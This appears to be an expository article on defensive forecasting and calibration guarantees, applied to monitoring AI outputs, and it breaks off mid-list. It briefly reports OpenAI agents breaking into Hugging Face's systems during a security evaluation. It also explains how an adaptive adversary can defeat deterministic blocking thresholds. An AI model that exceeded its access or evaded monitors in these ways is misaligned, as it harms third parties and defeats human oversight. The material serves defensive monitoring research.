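# Forecasting and decision rules with distribution-free guarantees for monitoring AI outputs

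## What is promised when nothing is assumed about the data?

Sequential forecasting is the study, within statistics and learning theory, of predictions made one after another, usually with the outcome of each known before the next is due. Daily weather forecasting is the textbook example. Some sequential forecasting methods have proven guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent to make the method fail. Researchers now apply these methods to AI systems, where an automatic monitor has to judge whether each output of a language model or an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) is acceptable.

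Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, use a basketball player's free throws to explain how a proof about forecasts can do without any assumption about what is being forecast. Anyone can compute the player's past success rate, whether or not the next throw goes in. No statistic of the past throws can establish that this rate is informative about the next one. The formal guarantees rest only on this kind of computation, comparing the method's record with the data that occurred. Defensive forecasting is a way of choosing each forecast so that it corrects the errors in that record.

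### One round of monitoring

Monitoring proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same order of events:

1. An output arrives, and a cheap monitor gives it a score.
2. The method issues a forecast, meaning a probability that the output is bad, or it takes a decision: allow the output, block it, or send it to an audit.
3. A label may follow, which settles whether the output was acceptable or bad.

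An audit is a costly check by a person or a strong tool that reveals the label. The guarantees assume this label is correct, so they don't cover an auditor's mistakes. Most of the theory also starts with the case where a label arrives in every round, which is rare in real monitoring.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad. A cheap monitor gives each output a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Auditing one output costs 10 dollars, so auditing all of them would cost 100,000 dollars, and the owner wants to spend far less. These figures are invented to illustrate the size of the guarantees.

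Suppose the method blocks 500 of the 10,000 outputs, and 150 of those are bad. It misses the other 50 of the 200 bad outputs, a missed-detection rate of 25%. It also blocks 350 of the 9,800 acceptable outputs, a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%. The two rates need to be tracked separately because bad outputs are rare. The method makes 400 mistakes in total, an error rate of 4%, while a monitor that allows everything catches no bad outputs but has an error rate of only 2%.

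OpenAI runs a roughly similar system on its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of layers: activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and finally a human response. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from the probes in order to catch more, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, and also forwards a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Some traffic, including its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, goes straight to the reviewer. Applying the same 5% rule in the running example would add 475 audits, which on average would find two or three of the 50 bad outputs that had been missed.

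### Regret, calibration error and a target rate

The guarantees come in three forms. Low regret is a promise about decisions. It needs a loss for each kind of mistake and a benchmark, a set of rules with which to compare the method. Regret after $T$ rounds is the method's total loss minus that of the best rule in the benchmark, chosen in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(a_t,y_t)\;-\;\min_{b\in\mathcal B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(b(s_t),y_t)$$

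Here $s_t$ is the score in round $t$, $a_t$ the decision, $y_t$ the label, $\ell$ the loss and $\mathcal B$ the benchmark. The guarantee is that $R_T/T$ goes to zero, or stays below it, as the number of rounds grows. Suppose a missed bad output adds 20 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1. The method above then has a loss of 50 × 20 + 350 = 1,350. If the best fixed threshold on the score would have missed 40 bad outputs and raised 300 false alarms, its loss would have been 1,100, and the method's regret is 250, or 0.025 per round. Perdomo and Recht state regret against a weaker benchmark, the best constant action. Always allowing would have had a loss of 4,000 and always blocking 9,800, so the method's regret against that benchmark is minus 2,650. Because the benchmark changes the result this much, a regret figure means little without it.

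Low calibration error is a promise about forecasts. Among the outputs to which the method gave probability $p$, a fraction of about $p$ should turn out bad. With $n_p$ for the number of such outputs and $f_p$ for the fraction of them that were bad, the calibration error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p} n_p\,\lvert f_p-p\rvert$$

and the promise is again that it goes to zero. Suppose the method gave the 500 blocked outputs a probability of 30% and the other 9,500 a probability of 1%. The first group contained 150 bad outputs, exactly as forecast. In the second the forecasts implied 95 bad outputs and there were 50, so the error is 45/10,000, or 0.0045. Some works use a variant. Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, square the terms before adding them up. They also point out why the definition has to use frequencies: on an arbitrary sequence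 the labels need not be random at all, and "the probability that this output is bad" then has no meaning to which a forecast could correspond.

The last promise concerns an error rate that the owner picks in advance. Write $e_t=1$ if the method errs in round $t$ and $0$ otherwise, $N$ for the number of rounds that count, and $\alpha$ for the target. The promise is that the gap

$$\left\lvert\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} e_t-\alpha\right\rvert$$

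shrinks to zero. For a missed-detection rate only the rounds with bad outputs count, so a target of 10% allows 20 misses among the 200. Online versions of conformal prediction, a family of methods that put error margins around the answers of any model, give guarantees of this kind. Hitting the target is no proof of a good monitor, though. One that ignored the scores and blocked a random 90% of everything would also miss about 20 bad outputs, at the price of some 8,800 false alarms.

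### Averages and single outputs

All three formulas average over rounds, so they guarantee nothing about a particular output. The 20 permitted misses can fall anywhere in the sequence, even one after another on a single afternoon. Missing a rude reply raises the missed-detection rate as much as missing a leaked password. A 10% rate also doesn't mean that the current output, if bad, has a 10% chance of being missed, because an arbitrary sequence comes with no probabilities for individual outputs.

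Guarantees about averages also take many rounds to tighten, and they can still be loose compared with the failure rate when failures are rare. The bound that Marx and colleagues prove for their measure of miscalibration shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. With a constant of 1, a bound of that form allows a gap of 0.2 after 25 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. But 1% of 10,000 rounds is 100 outputs, and only 200 of the 10,000 were bad. A method could therefore satisfy the bound while its forecasts implied half as many bad outputs as there were.

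### A ladder of assumptions

How much such a guarantee is worth depends on what must be assumed about the data to prove it. These assumptions range from fairly strict to none.

**Exchangeable data.** A sequence $(z_1,\dots,z_T)$ is exchangeable if its joint distribution does not depend on the order, so every reordering of it is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, randomly shuffling the 10,000 outputs of the running example gives an exchangeable sequence that is not independent, since after the 200th bad output all the rest must be acceptable. Exchangeability makes past outputs a fair comparison for the next one, whose score is as likely to rank first among the scores so far as to rank last (ties aside). The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) notes that exchangeable items all share one distribution.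 An update that makes the agent fail more often from the 5,000th output on therefore breaks the condition.

**Data that change in limited ways.** *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes the usual violations of exchangeability, which are drift in the distribution and dependence between items close together in time. Guarantees in this category allow for some drift or dependence but typically weaken as the change grows, so a user who wants a numerical guarantee has to know or bound the amount of change.

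**Arbitrary sequences with an oblivious adversary.** Here the proof assumes nothing about how the data arose. An adversary may choose all 10,000 outputs and their labels to make the monitor fail, but must fix the whole list before the first round. An attacker who prepares a file of hostile prompts and submits it without looking at the replies comes close to this, at least if the agent's answers do not depend on the monitor.

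**Arbitrary sequences with an adaptive adversary.** The adversary now picks each item after seeing the method's past moves. An example is a user who rewords a blocked request until the monitor lets a version through.

The two kinds of adversary differ only when the method uses randomness, because an adversary who knows a deterministic method can work out all its moves and write a sequence that defeats it in advance. To defeat calibration, the adversary makes the output bad whenever the forecast probability of a bad output is below one half, and acceptable otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) credits Oakes with the first examples of sequences that defeat deterministic forecasters, and Foster and Vohra with the solution of drawing each forecast at random. The adversary may know the odds of the draw but must choose the outcome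 before seeing its result.

Marx and colleagues allow an even stronger adversary, which sees the current forecast before it chooses the label. Their guarantee still holds because their measure of calibration treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. The adversary can therefore no longer exploit the tiny difference between a forecast just below one half and one just above it.

A guarantee proved against an adaptive adversary also holds under any stronger assumption about the data. But as Marx and colleagues say, the weather is not chosen to defeat forecasters, and a forecaster who makes roughly correct assumptions will often predict better than one who makes none. How much is lost by dropping assumptions depends on the kind of guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) reports that in ordinary online learning, which measures performance by regret, essentially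 nothing is lost in moving from independent draws to arbitrary sequences. For prediction sets, where a method must balance the size of the set against how often the truth falls outside it, the paper finds very different trade-offs for exchangeable and arbitrary data.

### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Papers that make very different assumptions about the data call their guarantees distribution-free, and those guarantees are sometimes weaker than the term suggests.

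In the weaker sense, the data come from some probability distribution, and the guarantee holds whichever one it is. The standard result of this type is in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). The method uses past cases to build a set of plausible answers for the next one, and the set contains the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the user picks the error level $\alpha$ beforehand (0.1 for a 90% guarantee). This holds for any predictive model, even a very poor one, and for small samples, but the data must be independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), which has "distribution-free" in its subtitle, also assumes exchangeability. Both works state this condition, although the term "distribution-free" does not convey it.

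In the stronger sense, a distribution-free guarantee assumes no distribution for the data. It applies to the sequence that occurred, and any probability in it comes from the method's own randomization. "Measure-free" is a better name, since a measure is an assignment of probabilities. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a practical reason for working this way: the information that arrives before each forecast may depend on everything that went before, and it is preferable to keep that information "free of any probabilities" than to invent a probability law for it.

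The other name, "game-theoretic", comes from the way such works test a forecaster. In *Defensive forecasting*, a player called Forecaster announces a probability, a second player called Skeptic bets against it at the odds it implies, and a third, Reality, then reveals the outcome. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and may never make a bet that could put him in debt. If Forecaster says 2%, a bet that pays 10 on a bad output costs Skeptic 0.20, so he gains 9.80 if the output is bad and loses 0.20 if it is acceptable. The richer Skeptic gets, the more strongly Forecaster's probabilities are refuted, and the test requires no assumption about how Reality picks the outcomes. *Prequential probability* (2009) proves that game-theoretic and ordinary probability agree on a very wide class of events when a test uses only forecasts and outcomes, so switching to game-theoretic language need not change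 the verdict on a forecaster.

### AI outputs on the ladder

There is little reason to assume that data from language models in use are exchangeable. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several things that undermine this assumption: users adapt to earlier replies, tools create feedback loops, retrieval sources change, and developers update the model. Adversarial use undermines it further.

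Developers are relying more on monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, set the goal of monitoring the written reasoning of its models in all workloads where they have tools. OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, so a false alarm can halt a training run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported monitoring across most internal and external deployments. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it cannot yet measure the missed-detection rate with confidence on open-ended real traffic.

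## How can forecasts be reliable without knowledge of the future?

An adversary can make any single prediction wrong, so the guarantees apply to the record of past forecasts and labels, as in the free-throw example. Each method in this section starts from a stated test of that record, and "reliable" means that the record passes the test. The method chooses each forecast so that the record keeps passing, whichever label comes next.

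### Skeptic's capital

The game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality is a general way to write such tests down. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a version of probability theory on it in a book of 2001. In symbols, Skeptic's bet in round $n$ is to buy $s_n$ tickets at a price equal to the forecast $p_n$, or to sell tickets if $s_n$ is negative. Each ticket pays the label $y_n$, which is 1 for a bad output and 0 for an acceptable one. His capital, which starts at $K_0=1$ and may never fall below zero, changes by

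$$K_n=K_{n-1}+s_n\,(y_n-p_n)$$

This capital can reasonably be treated as a measure of how badly the forecasts have failed. If the labels come from some probability distribution and Forecaster announces its true conditional probabilities, Skeptic's chance of ever multiplying his capital by 20 is at most 1 in 20. Conversely, by a theorem of Jean Ville, for any event with a probability below 1 in 20, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies his capital by more than 20 whenever the event happens. Any ordinary statistical test of the forecasts therefore has a corresponding betting strategy, so a monitor can use capital as evidence for an alarm.

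A test for forecasts that are too low on average shows how this works. In each round Skeptic buys tickets numbering a small fraction $\epsilon$ of his capital, so his capital after $n$ rounds is the product of the factors $1+\epsilon(y_i-p_i)$. He gets rich if bad outputs keep turning up more often than forecast. If his capital is still below $C$, a short calculation in *Defensive forecasting* shows that

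$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\;\le\;\frac{\ln C}{\epsilon n}+\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.02$ and capital below 20 after 10,000 rounds, the average forecast was at most 0.035 below the share of bad outputs. Forecaster can therefore guarantee that the bias is small by keeping this particular Skeptic's capital low.

### Making Skeptic show the bet first

Forecaster can't keep Skeptic from multiplying his capital if Skeptic and Reality work together. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) gives a simple strategy for the pair. If the forecast is below one half, Skeptic buys enough tickets to double his capital if the output is bad, and Reality makes it bad. Otherwise, Skeptic sells enough tickets to double his capital if the output is acceptable, and Reality makes it acceptable. After 20 rounds, his capital has grown more than a millionfold.

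*Defensive forecasting* changes the order of play. Before the forecast, Skeptic has to announce how his bet will depend on it, as a function $S_n(p)$. This function must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast changes the bet only slightly. Forecaster then has a safe reply in every round:

- If $S_n(p)=0$ for some $p$, Forecaster announces that $p$, and Skeptic places no bet.
- If $S_n$ is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1.
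- If $S_n$ is negative everywhere, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic sells tickets for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

A continuous function can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so there are no other cases. Suppose Skeptic will buy 5 tickets at a forecast of 1% and sell 5 at 3%, with the number changing steadily in between. Forecaster says 2%, and Skeptic doesn't trade. Skeptic's capital never rises above its starting value, even if Reality sees each forecast before choosing the label.

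The proof gives a general way to build forecasting methods. The first step is to express a law of probability, such as the law of large numbers, as a continuous betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich when the law fails. Forecaster's replies to that strategy are then forecasts that obey the law on every sequence.

### Correcting the running error

Perdomo and Recht reach the same method by algebra, without the players. Their simplest test asks whether the average forecast matches the share of bad outputs. Let

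$$S_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}(y_s-p_s)$$

be the running error, which is positive if the forecasts so far have been too low in total. Write $d_t=y_t-p_t$ for the error in round $t$ alone. After that round the square of the running error is

$$S_t^2=S_{t-1}^2+2\,d_t\,S_{t-1}+d_t^2$$

Forecaster knows $S_{t-1}$ but not $y_t$. If $S_{t-1}$ is positive, a forecast of 1 makes $d_t$ zero or negative, so the middle term can't be positive. If $S_{t-1}$ is negative, a forecast of 0 has the same effect, and if it is zero the middle term vanishes whatever the forecast. Each round therefore adds at most $d_t^2$ to the square of the running error, and that is at most 1. By induction $S_T^2\le T$, and dividing by $T$ gives

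$$\left\lvert\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}y_t\right\rvert\le\frac{1}{\sqrt T}$$

Here is the rule "forecast 1 if $S$ is positive, otherwise 0" on the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 0:

| Round | $S$ before | Forecast | Label | $S$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts add up to 3 and so do the labels, so the two averages agree exactly. Four of the five forecasts are wrong.

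After the first round, each forecast repeats the last label. (In their text, Perdomo and Recht break the tie at $S=0$ the other way. That would give 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 here, which also satisfies the bound but isn't the repeat-the-last-label rule they describe.) The rule follows from the test and doesn't assume that the next output will resemble the last one. On this test, the running error always equals the last label, so the gap between the averages is at most $1/T$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is at most one output, compared with 100 under the general bound.

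The match is suspiciously good. With a fair coin, always forecasting the true probability of one half typically gives a running error of around 50 after 10,000 tosses. In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk points out that a forecaster who starts at one half and then repeats the last result has a running error of exactly one half, up or down, after every toss. This rule does better on the stated test than the true probability does, yet it is wrong on about half the tosses. Vovk has little doubt that true probabilities are more useful than contrived ones, but leaves open which property makes them more useful, a question he calls the "puzzle of the iterated logarithm".

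### Tests with features

A more demanding test is harder to pass with uninformative forecasts. Forecaster may have other information $x_t$ about an output, such as the cheap monitor's score or the tool the agent used. Perdomo and Recht put the quantities to be tested in a list of numbers $\Phi(x,p)$, called features, which may also depend on the forecast. The goal is now to keep the average of $(y_t-p_t)\,\Phi(x_t,p_t)$ close to zero for every feature at once, so that the errors don't line up with any of them.

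The algebra carries over with vectors. For a candidate forecast $p$, the quantity that decides the sign of the middle term is now

$$S_t(p)=\Bigl\langle\Phi(x_t,p),\;\sum_{s<t}d_s\,\Phi(x_s,p_s)\Bigr\rangle$$

The sum collects the past errors $d_s$, each multiplied by the features of its round. The angle brackets are an inner product, which acts as a measure of similarity, so past errors count most if they occurred in situations like the present one. The method first checks the two ends. If $S_t(1)\ge0$ it forecasts 1, and otherwise, if $S_t(0)\le0$, it forecasts 0. If neither holds, $S_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and a binary search finds a forecast in between where it is zero. The search halves the interval again and again, keeping the half in which the sign changes. An approximate root is good enough, so a round takes little computing. If $M$ is the largest possible length of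 the feature vector, the same induction gives

$$\left\lVert\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-p_t)\,\Phi(x_t,p_t)\right\rVert\le\frac{M}{\sqrt T}$$

The features must be continuous in $p$, as Skeptic's bets must be. $S_t(p)$ is itself a bet that Skeptic could announce.

With the features $(1,p)$, the test also detects whether high forecasts are too high. Starting again from a forecast of 0, the method makes the same forecasts as before on the five labels above, then forecasts 0 in the sixth round. If the sixth output is bad, the running total becomes $S(p)=1-2p$. The 1 means that the forecasts have been too low overall, and the $-2p$ comes from the two occasions on which a forecast of 1 was wrong. The root is 0.5, so the seventh forecast is the first one strictly between 0 and 1. The eighth forecast is 0.86 if the seventh output is bad and 0.22 if it is acceptable.

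For the agent with 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad, suppose the features are a constant 1 and a marker for outputs where the agent used a browser. Then $M=\sqrt2$, and the summed error can be as large as 141 outputs, both overall and among the browser outputs, which is a loose bound when only 200 outputs are bad. The induction proves a tighter bound, because it adds up the actual squared errors and replaces each with 1 only in the last step. If the forecasts all stay near 2%, the squared errors sum to about 196 and the bound falls to about 20 outputs. But the method doesn't guarantee that its forecasts will stay low.

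Vovk's version also pulls the forecasts slightly towards one half. It cuts the worst case to $M/(2\sqrt T)$, and its detailed bound depends only on the forecasts and features, so a user can compute it without waiting for the labels. He also proves that Reality has a strategy that makes the error at least that large against any forecaster, so no better guarantee of this form is possible.

Joining feature lists is an easy way to combine several tests, but it increases $M$. With 100 features, each between 0 and 1, $M$ can be as high as 10, which makes the bound after 10,000 rounds 0.1, five times the share of bad outputs in the example. The betting version has the same weakness. Skeptic can divide his starting capital among many strategies, and his total capital becomes infinite if the capital in any one of them does. But Vovk and Shafer concede that the total grows more slowly than the capital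 of the successful strategy, so they warn against making too much of the possibility of covering every test.

*Defensive forecasting* also reports a small experiment. The method used a similarity measure that considers only the forecasts and gives weight only to rounds where they are nearly the same. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from a running average. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas the running average would still be near 0.25 after all the zeros. When 1,000 ones came next, the forecasts rose but lingered around one half. The method can therefore react to change, even though its proof contains no model of change.

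More recent work replaces hand-picked features with learned ones. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) starts from a class of weak prediction rules. Its method competes with the best combination of these rules on the Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts), even when an adaptive adversary chooses the sequence. It needs one learner for the weak class, while the earlier methods the paper compares it with maintain many.

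### Outcomes that look like coin flips

Passing such a test has a useful consequence, which Perdomo and Recht call outcome indistinguishability, after Dwork and colleagues. Imagine that someone replaces every real label by the result of a biased coin flip, with the announced forecast as the probability of "bad". Now apply a test $f(x,p,y)$ to both records and compare the averages. For a label that is either 0 or 1, the difference in round $t$ is

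$$(y_t-p_t)\,\bigl[f(x_t,p_t,1)-f(x_t,p_t,0)\bigr]$$

If the bracket is a weighted sum of the features, with weight vector $v$, then the two averages differ by at most $M\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt T$. This bound holds for all such tests at once. The real labels therefore look, under these tests, as if they were drawn from the forecasts, although they may not be random at all.

The five labels above show why the set of tests matters. The forecasts were 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, so simulating the labels by flipping coins with those probabilities would produce the same sequence. Three fifths of the outputs are bad in both the simulated and the real record, so a test of the average cannot distinguish them. A test of how often the label matches the forecast can, because they match 100% of the time in the simulated record and 20% in the real one.

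That second test is $f=py+(1-p)(1-y)$, the probability that the forecast gave to the label that occurred. Its bracket is $2p-1$, a combination of the features 1 and $p$, so the guarantee covers the test once $p$ is added to the features. The gap is then at most about 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. To meet this standard on unpredictable labels, the forecasts must move away from 0 and 1, as they began to do in the seventh round.

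Losses can also serve as tests. Suppose letting a bad output through incurs a loss of 20, and the test is the loss from allowing every output. With features of length at most 1, the actual average loss and the average loss computed from the forecasts differ by at most 0.2 per output after 10,000 rounds. The actual loss in the example is 0.4 per output, so the forecasts give only a rough estimate of it at that point.

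### The sequence of Oakes and Dawid

Full calibration requires the frequencies to be right within every range of forecasts, which is more than any fixed, finite list of continuous features can test. No deterministic method can achieve this on all sequences, because the adversary from the previous section can make the output bad exactly when the forecast is below one half. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, attributes this argument to Oakes and a different proof to Dawid. Vovk and Shafer trace the idea back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

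Calibration fails because the errors within each group of forecasts have the same sign. Every output with a forecast below one half is bad, and every output in the upper group is acceptable, so the errors within a group never cancel, however long the sequence runs. If the forecasting rule repeats the last label, this adversary produces the labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the forecasts are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Every forecast is wrong, but the average forecast still matches the average label overall.

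There are two ways around the counterexample. One is to replace sharp tests, such as whether a forecast lies below 0.5, with continuous tests, which give each forecast a weight that rises and falls smoothly around some value. Against the adversary, defensive forecasting with enough narrow tests of this kind moves its forecasts closer and closer to 0.5, some just below and some just above. About half the outputs with forecasts near 0.5 are bad, which matches the forecasts. The lower and upper groups are each still as miscalibrated as before, but *Defensive forecasting* argues that an observer who reads the forecasts to finite precision can't separate them. Vovk and Shafer add that only continuous functions are computable, so nobody could carry out the sharp test.

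The other way is to keep the discontinuous tests and hide the forecast from Reality until it has picked the label. In Vovk and Shafer's randomised game, Skeptic may announce any bounded function $S_n$, even a discontinuous one. Forecaster announces a probability distribution over forecasts, Reality picks the label knowing this distribution, and a random number generator then draws the forecast. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket if the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. If Forecaster announces a single forecast near 0.5, Reality can pick the label that lets Skeptic win about 0.5 in every round. But if Forecaster chooses between 0.499 and 0.5 with equal probability, Skeptic's expected gain is only 0.0005, whichever label Reality picks.

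The general proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. If Reality had to commit to a probability $q$ of a bad output, Forecaster could announce $q$ and hold Skeptic's expected gain to zero. By the theorem, since Forecaster has a good reply to each of Reality's mixed strategies, he also has a single mixed strategy that is good against everything Reality might do. The theorem requires a finite set of possible forecasts, so Forecaster chooses from a fine grid, which leaves Skeptic a small expected gain. Forecaster makes the grid fine enough to hold this gain to at most $\epsilon/2^n$ in round $n$, so the total over the whole game is at most $\epsilon$.

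Vovk and Shafer also express the result in terms of money. Forecaster starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the random number generator so that Skeptic's capital never exceeds $1+\epsilon$ times his own. Skeptic can then get rich only if Forecaster does too, which would show that the generator was faulty. So with a good generator, Forecaster can pass any given set of statistical tests that Skeptic can combine into one strategy.

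V'yugin shows that the grid has to become finer. If the possible forecasts always stay at least $\Delta$ apart, Reality can force a calibration error of at least $0.25\Delta$ again and again, either among the forecasts above one half or among the others. For forecasts in whole percentages, that error is 0.0025, or 25 outputs in 10,000.

In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) derives the randomised method from the continuous one. He smooths out the jumps in Skeptic's bet, finds the safe forecast for the smoothed version, and draws at random from forecasts close to it. For binary labels, two candidate forecasts are enough, and they can be arbitrarily close together. The same construction works for more than two outcomes. He credits Leonid Levin with stating the continuous result, in different terms, in 1976.

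The choice between the two ways matters for a monitor because a blocking threshold is itself a sharp edge. Suppose a monitor blocks every output with a forecast of 5% or more, and an adversary who sees the forecasts makes the output bad exactly when the forecast is below 5%. By the same reasoning as before, continuously calibrated forecasts will gather around 5%. About one output in twenty is then bad, as forecast, but the monitor lets every bad output through. Drawing the forecast at random stops the adversary from doing this, but only if the draw stays secret until the label is fixed.

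### From labels to generated text

These forecasts all concern a label with two values. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the approach to generative models, which here means models that produce a probability distribution over possible outcomes, such as the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In each round, the method receives some information $x_t$, outputs a distribution $\mu_t$, and then receives the real outcome. The indistinguishability gap measures how far the method fails. It is the difference between a test's total score on the real outcomes and its expected total score on outcomes drawn from the distributions $\mu_t$.

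Farina and Perdomo claim that this gap grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ on any sequence, so the average gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, and that the computing time per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They say theirs is the first efficient method to achieve this against infinite classes of tests for outcomes richer than yes or no. When the outcome is one of $d$ categories, the tests can use the entire announced distribution. When it is a single number, they can use a fixed number of the distribution's moments (the mean, the mean square and so on), and when it is a vector of length at most 1, they can use the mean and the covariances.

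Binary search doesn't work in many dimensions because there is no left or right to choose between, and finding a single safe forecast is computationally intractable in general. The method instead looks for a probability distribution over forecasts that keeps the middle term at or near zero on average for every possible outcome. Farina and Perdomo make this step efficient.

In the language example, a fixed network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and the tests are linear functions of that list, with separate weights for each possible next token. If the list and the weights both have norm at most 1, the average gap after $T$ tokens is at most $4/\sqrt T$, which is 0.04 after 10,000 tokens. The text so far consists of the real tokens, so the guarantee covers distributions for the next token but not long passages that the model writes by itself. It also doesn't ensure that the announced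 distributions are close in statistical distance to a true one, and an arbitrary sequence may not have a true distribution.

Another example is a system with a hidden state that evolves by fixed linear equations. The method produces distributions that the tests can't distinguish from the observations, including the covariances between them, without recovering the equations.

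## How quickly can calibration be achieved?

Sharp calibration compares forecasts with frequencies at each forecast value. It takes more rounds to achieve than matching overall averages, as in the previous section, and researchers have been trying since 1998 to find out how many more.

The standard measure, the $\ell_1$ calibration error, is the calibration error defined at the start without the division by $T$, so it is a number of outputs. It adds up, over all forecast values, the gap between the number of bad outputs that the forecasts implied and the number that occurred. Here is an example with 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad:

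| Forecast | Outputs | Bad outputs implied | Bad outputs found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The error is 50 outputs, or 0.005 per output. The 1% forecasts were too high and the 5% forecasts too low, but the gaps don't cancel because the error adds their absolute values.

### The choice of grid

In 1998, Foster and Vohra showed that a randomised forecaster can keep the expected $\ell_1$ error to order $T^{2/3}$, meaning at most some constant times $T^{2/3}$. This holds even against an adaptive adversary, as long as the adversary can't see the current forecast before choosing the label. (Deterministic forecasters can't achieve it, because of the counterexample of Oakes and Dawid.)

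The exponent comes from a trade-off that is easiest to see in a proof by Sergiu Hart, which Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, summarise. Hart first gives the forecaster an unfair advantage: it knows the probability with which the adversary will make the next output bad. The forecaster rounds this probability to the nearest point on a grid with spacing $1/m$. Two kinds of error follow:

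- Rounding shifts each forecast by at most $1/m$, so it adds at most $T/m$ in total.
- Even a correct probability rarely matches the frequency exactly. A forecast used $k$ times has a chance error of about $\sqrt k$. If the outputs spread evenly over $m$ grid points, these errors add up to $m\sqrt{T/m}=\sqrt{mT}$.

A finer grid reduces the rounding error, but it also leaves fewer outputs at each point, so less of the chance error cancels. For 10,000 outputs, leaving constants out:

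| Grid spacing | Rounding error | Chance error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 224 |
| 4.6% | 464 | 464 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |

The two errors balance at $m=T^{1/3}$, where each is $T^{2/3}$. The minimax theorem removes the unfair advantage, as it did in Vovk and Shafer's randomised game, but it only proves that a suitable forecaster exists. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a construction Foster published in 1999 reaches the same rate with a practical amount of computation by balancing the same two terms.

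### A gap between the bounds

A forecaster who honestly rounds the true probability can't achieve a calibration error below order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Qiao and Valiant describe an adversary who divides the rounds into $T^{1/3}$ periods and uses a different probability in each, so that chance error accumulates separately at every grid point. A less honest forecaster who announces the overall average in every round has an error of only order $\sqrt T$ against this adversary, because all the outputs share one forecast.

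Forecasters can also hide old errors by offsetting them with new ones. Suppose the first third of the labels are coin flips, the next third are all bad and the last third are all acceptable. A forecaster who said 50% during the coin flips can reach a final calibration error of zero by continuing to say 50% about outputs that are certain to be bad, or certain to be acceptable, until half of the outputs given that forecast have been bad.

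A lower bound is an error that no forecaster can avoid, so it must hold even for forecasters that use such tricks. For two decades the best known bound was $\sqrt T$, from an adversary who flips a fair coin in every round. Qiao and Valiant then proved that an adaptive adversary can force an expected error of order at least $T^{0.528}$ on every forecaster. Their adversary uses two techniques. In early stopping, it waits until the error is large and then repeats a single label so that the error can't shrink much. In sidestepping, it moves the probability of a bad output in a direction that makes past errors harder to cover up.

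The analysis uses a game on a row of cells, which represent ranges of forecasts from low to high. A plus sign in a cell means that forecasts in that range have been too low, and a minus sign means that they have been too high. One player, representing the adversary, picks an empty cell as the next true probability. The other, representing the forecaster, erases all plus signs to the right of that cell and all minus signs to its left, then puts a sign of its choice in the cell. Erasing a sign represents offsetting earlier errors. For example, if forecasts of 30% have been too low, the forecaster can repeat 30% for less risky outputs until the errors cancel out. The more signs remain, the larger the calibration error that the adversary can force.

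Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, let the adversary's player reuse emptied cells and showed that good strategies for the forecaster's player also translate into better forecasts. They proved two results:

- Some forecaster has an expected error of order at most $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$ against any adversary, for a constant $\varepsilon>0$ that they don't specify. This was the first improvement on the 1998 exponent.
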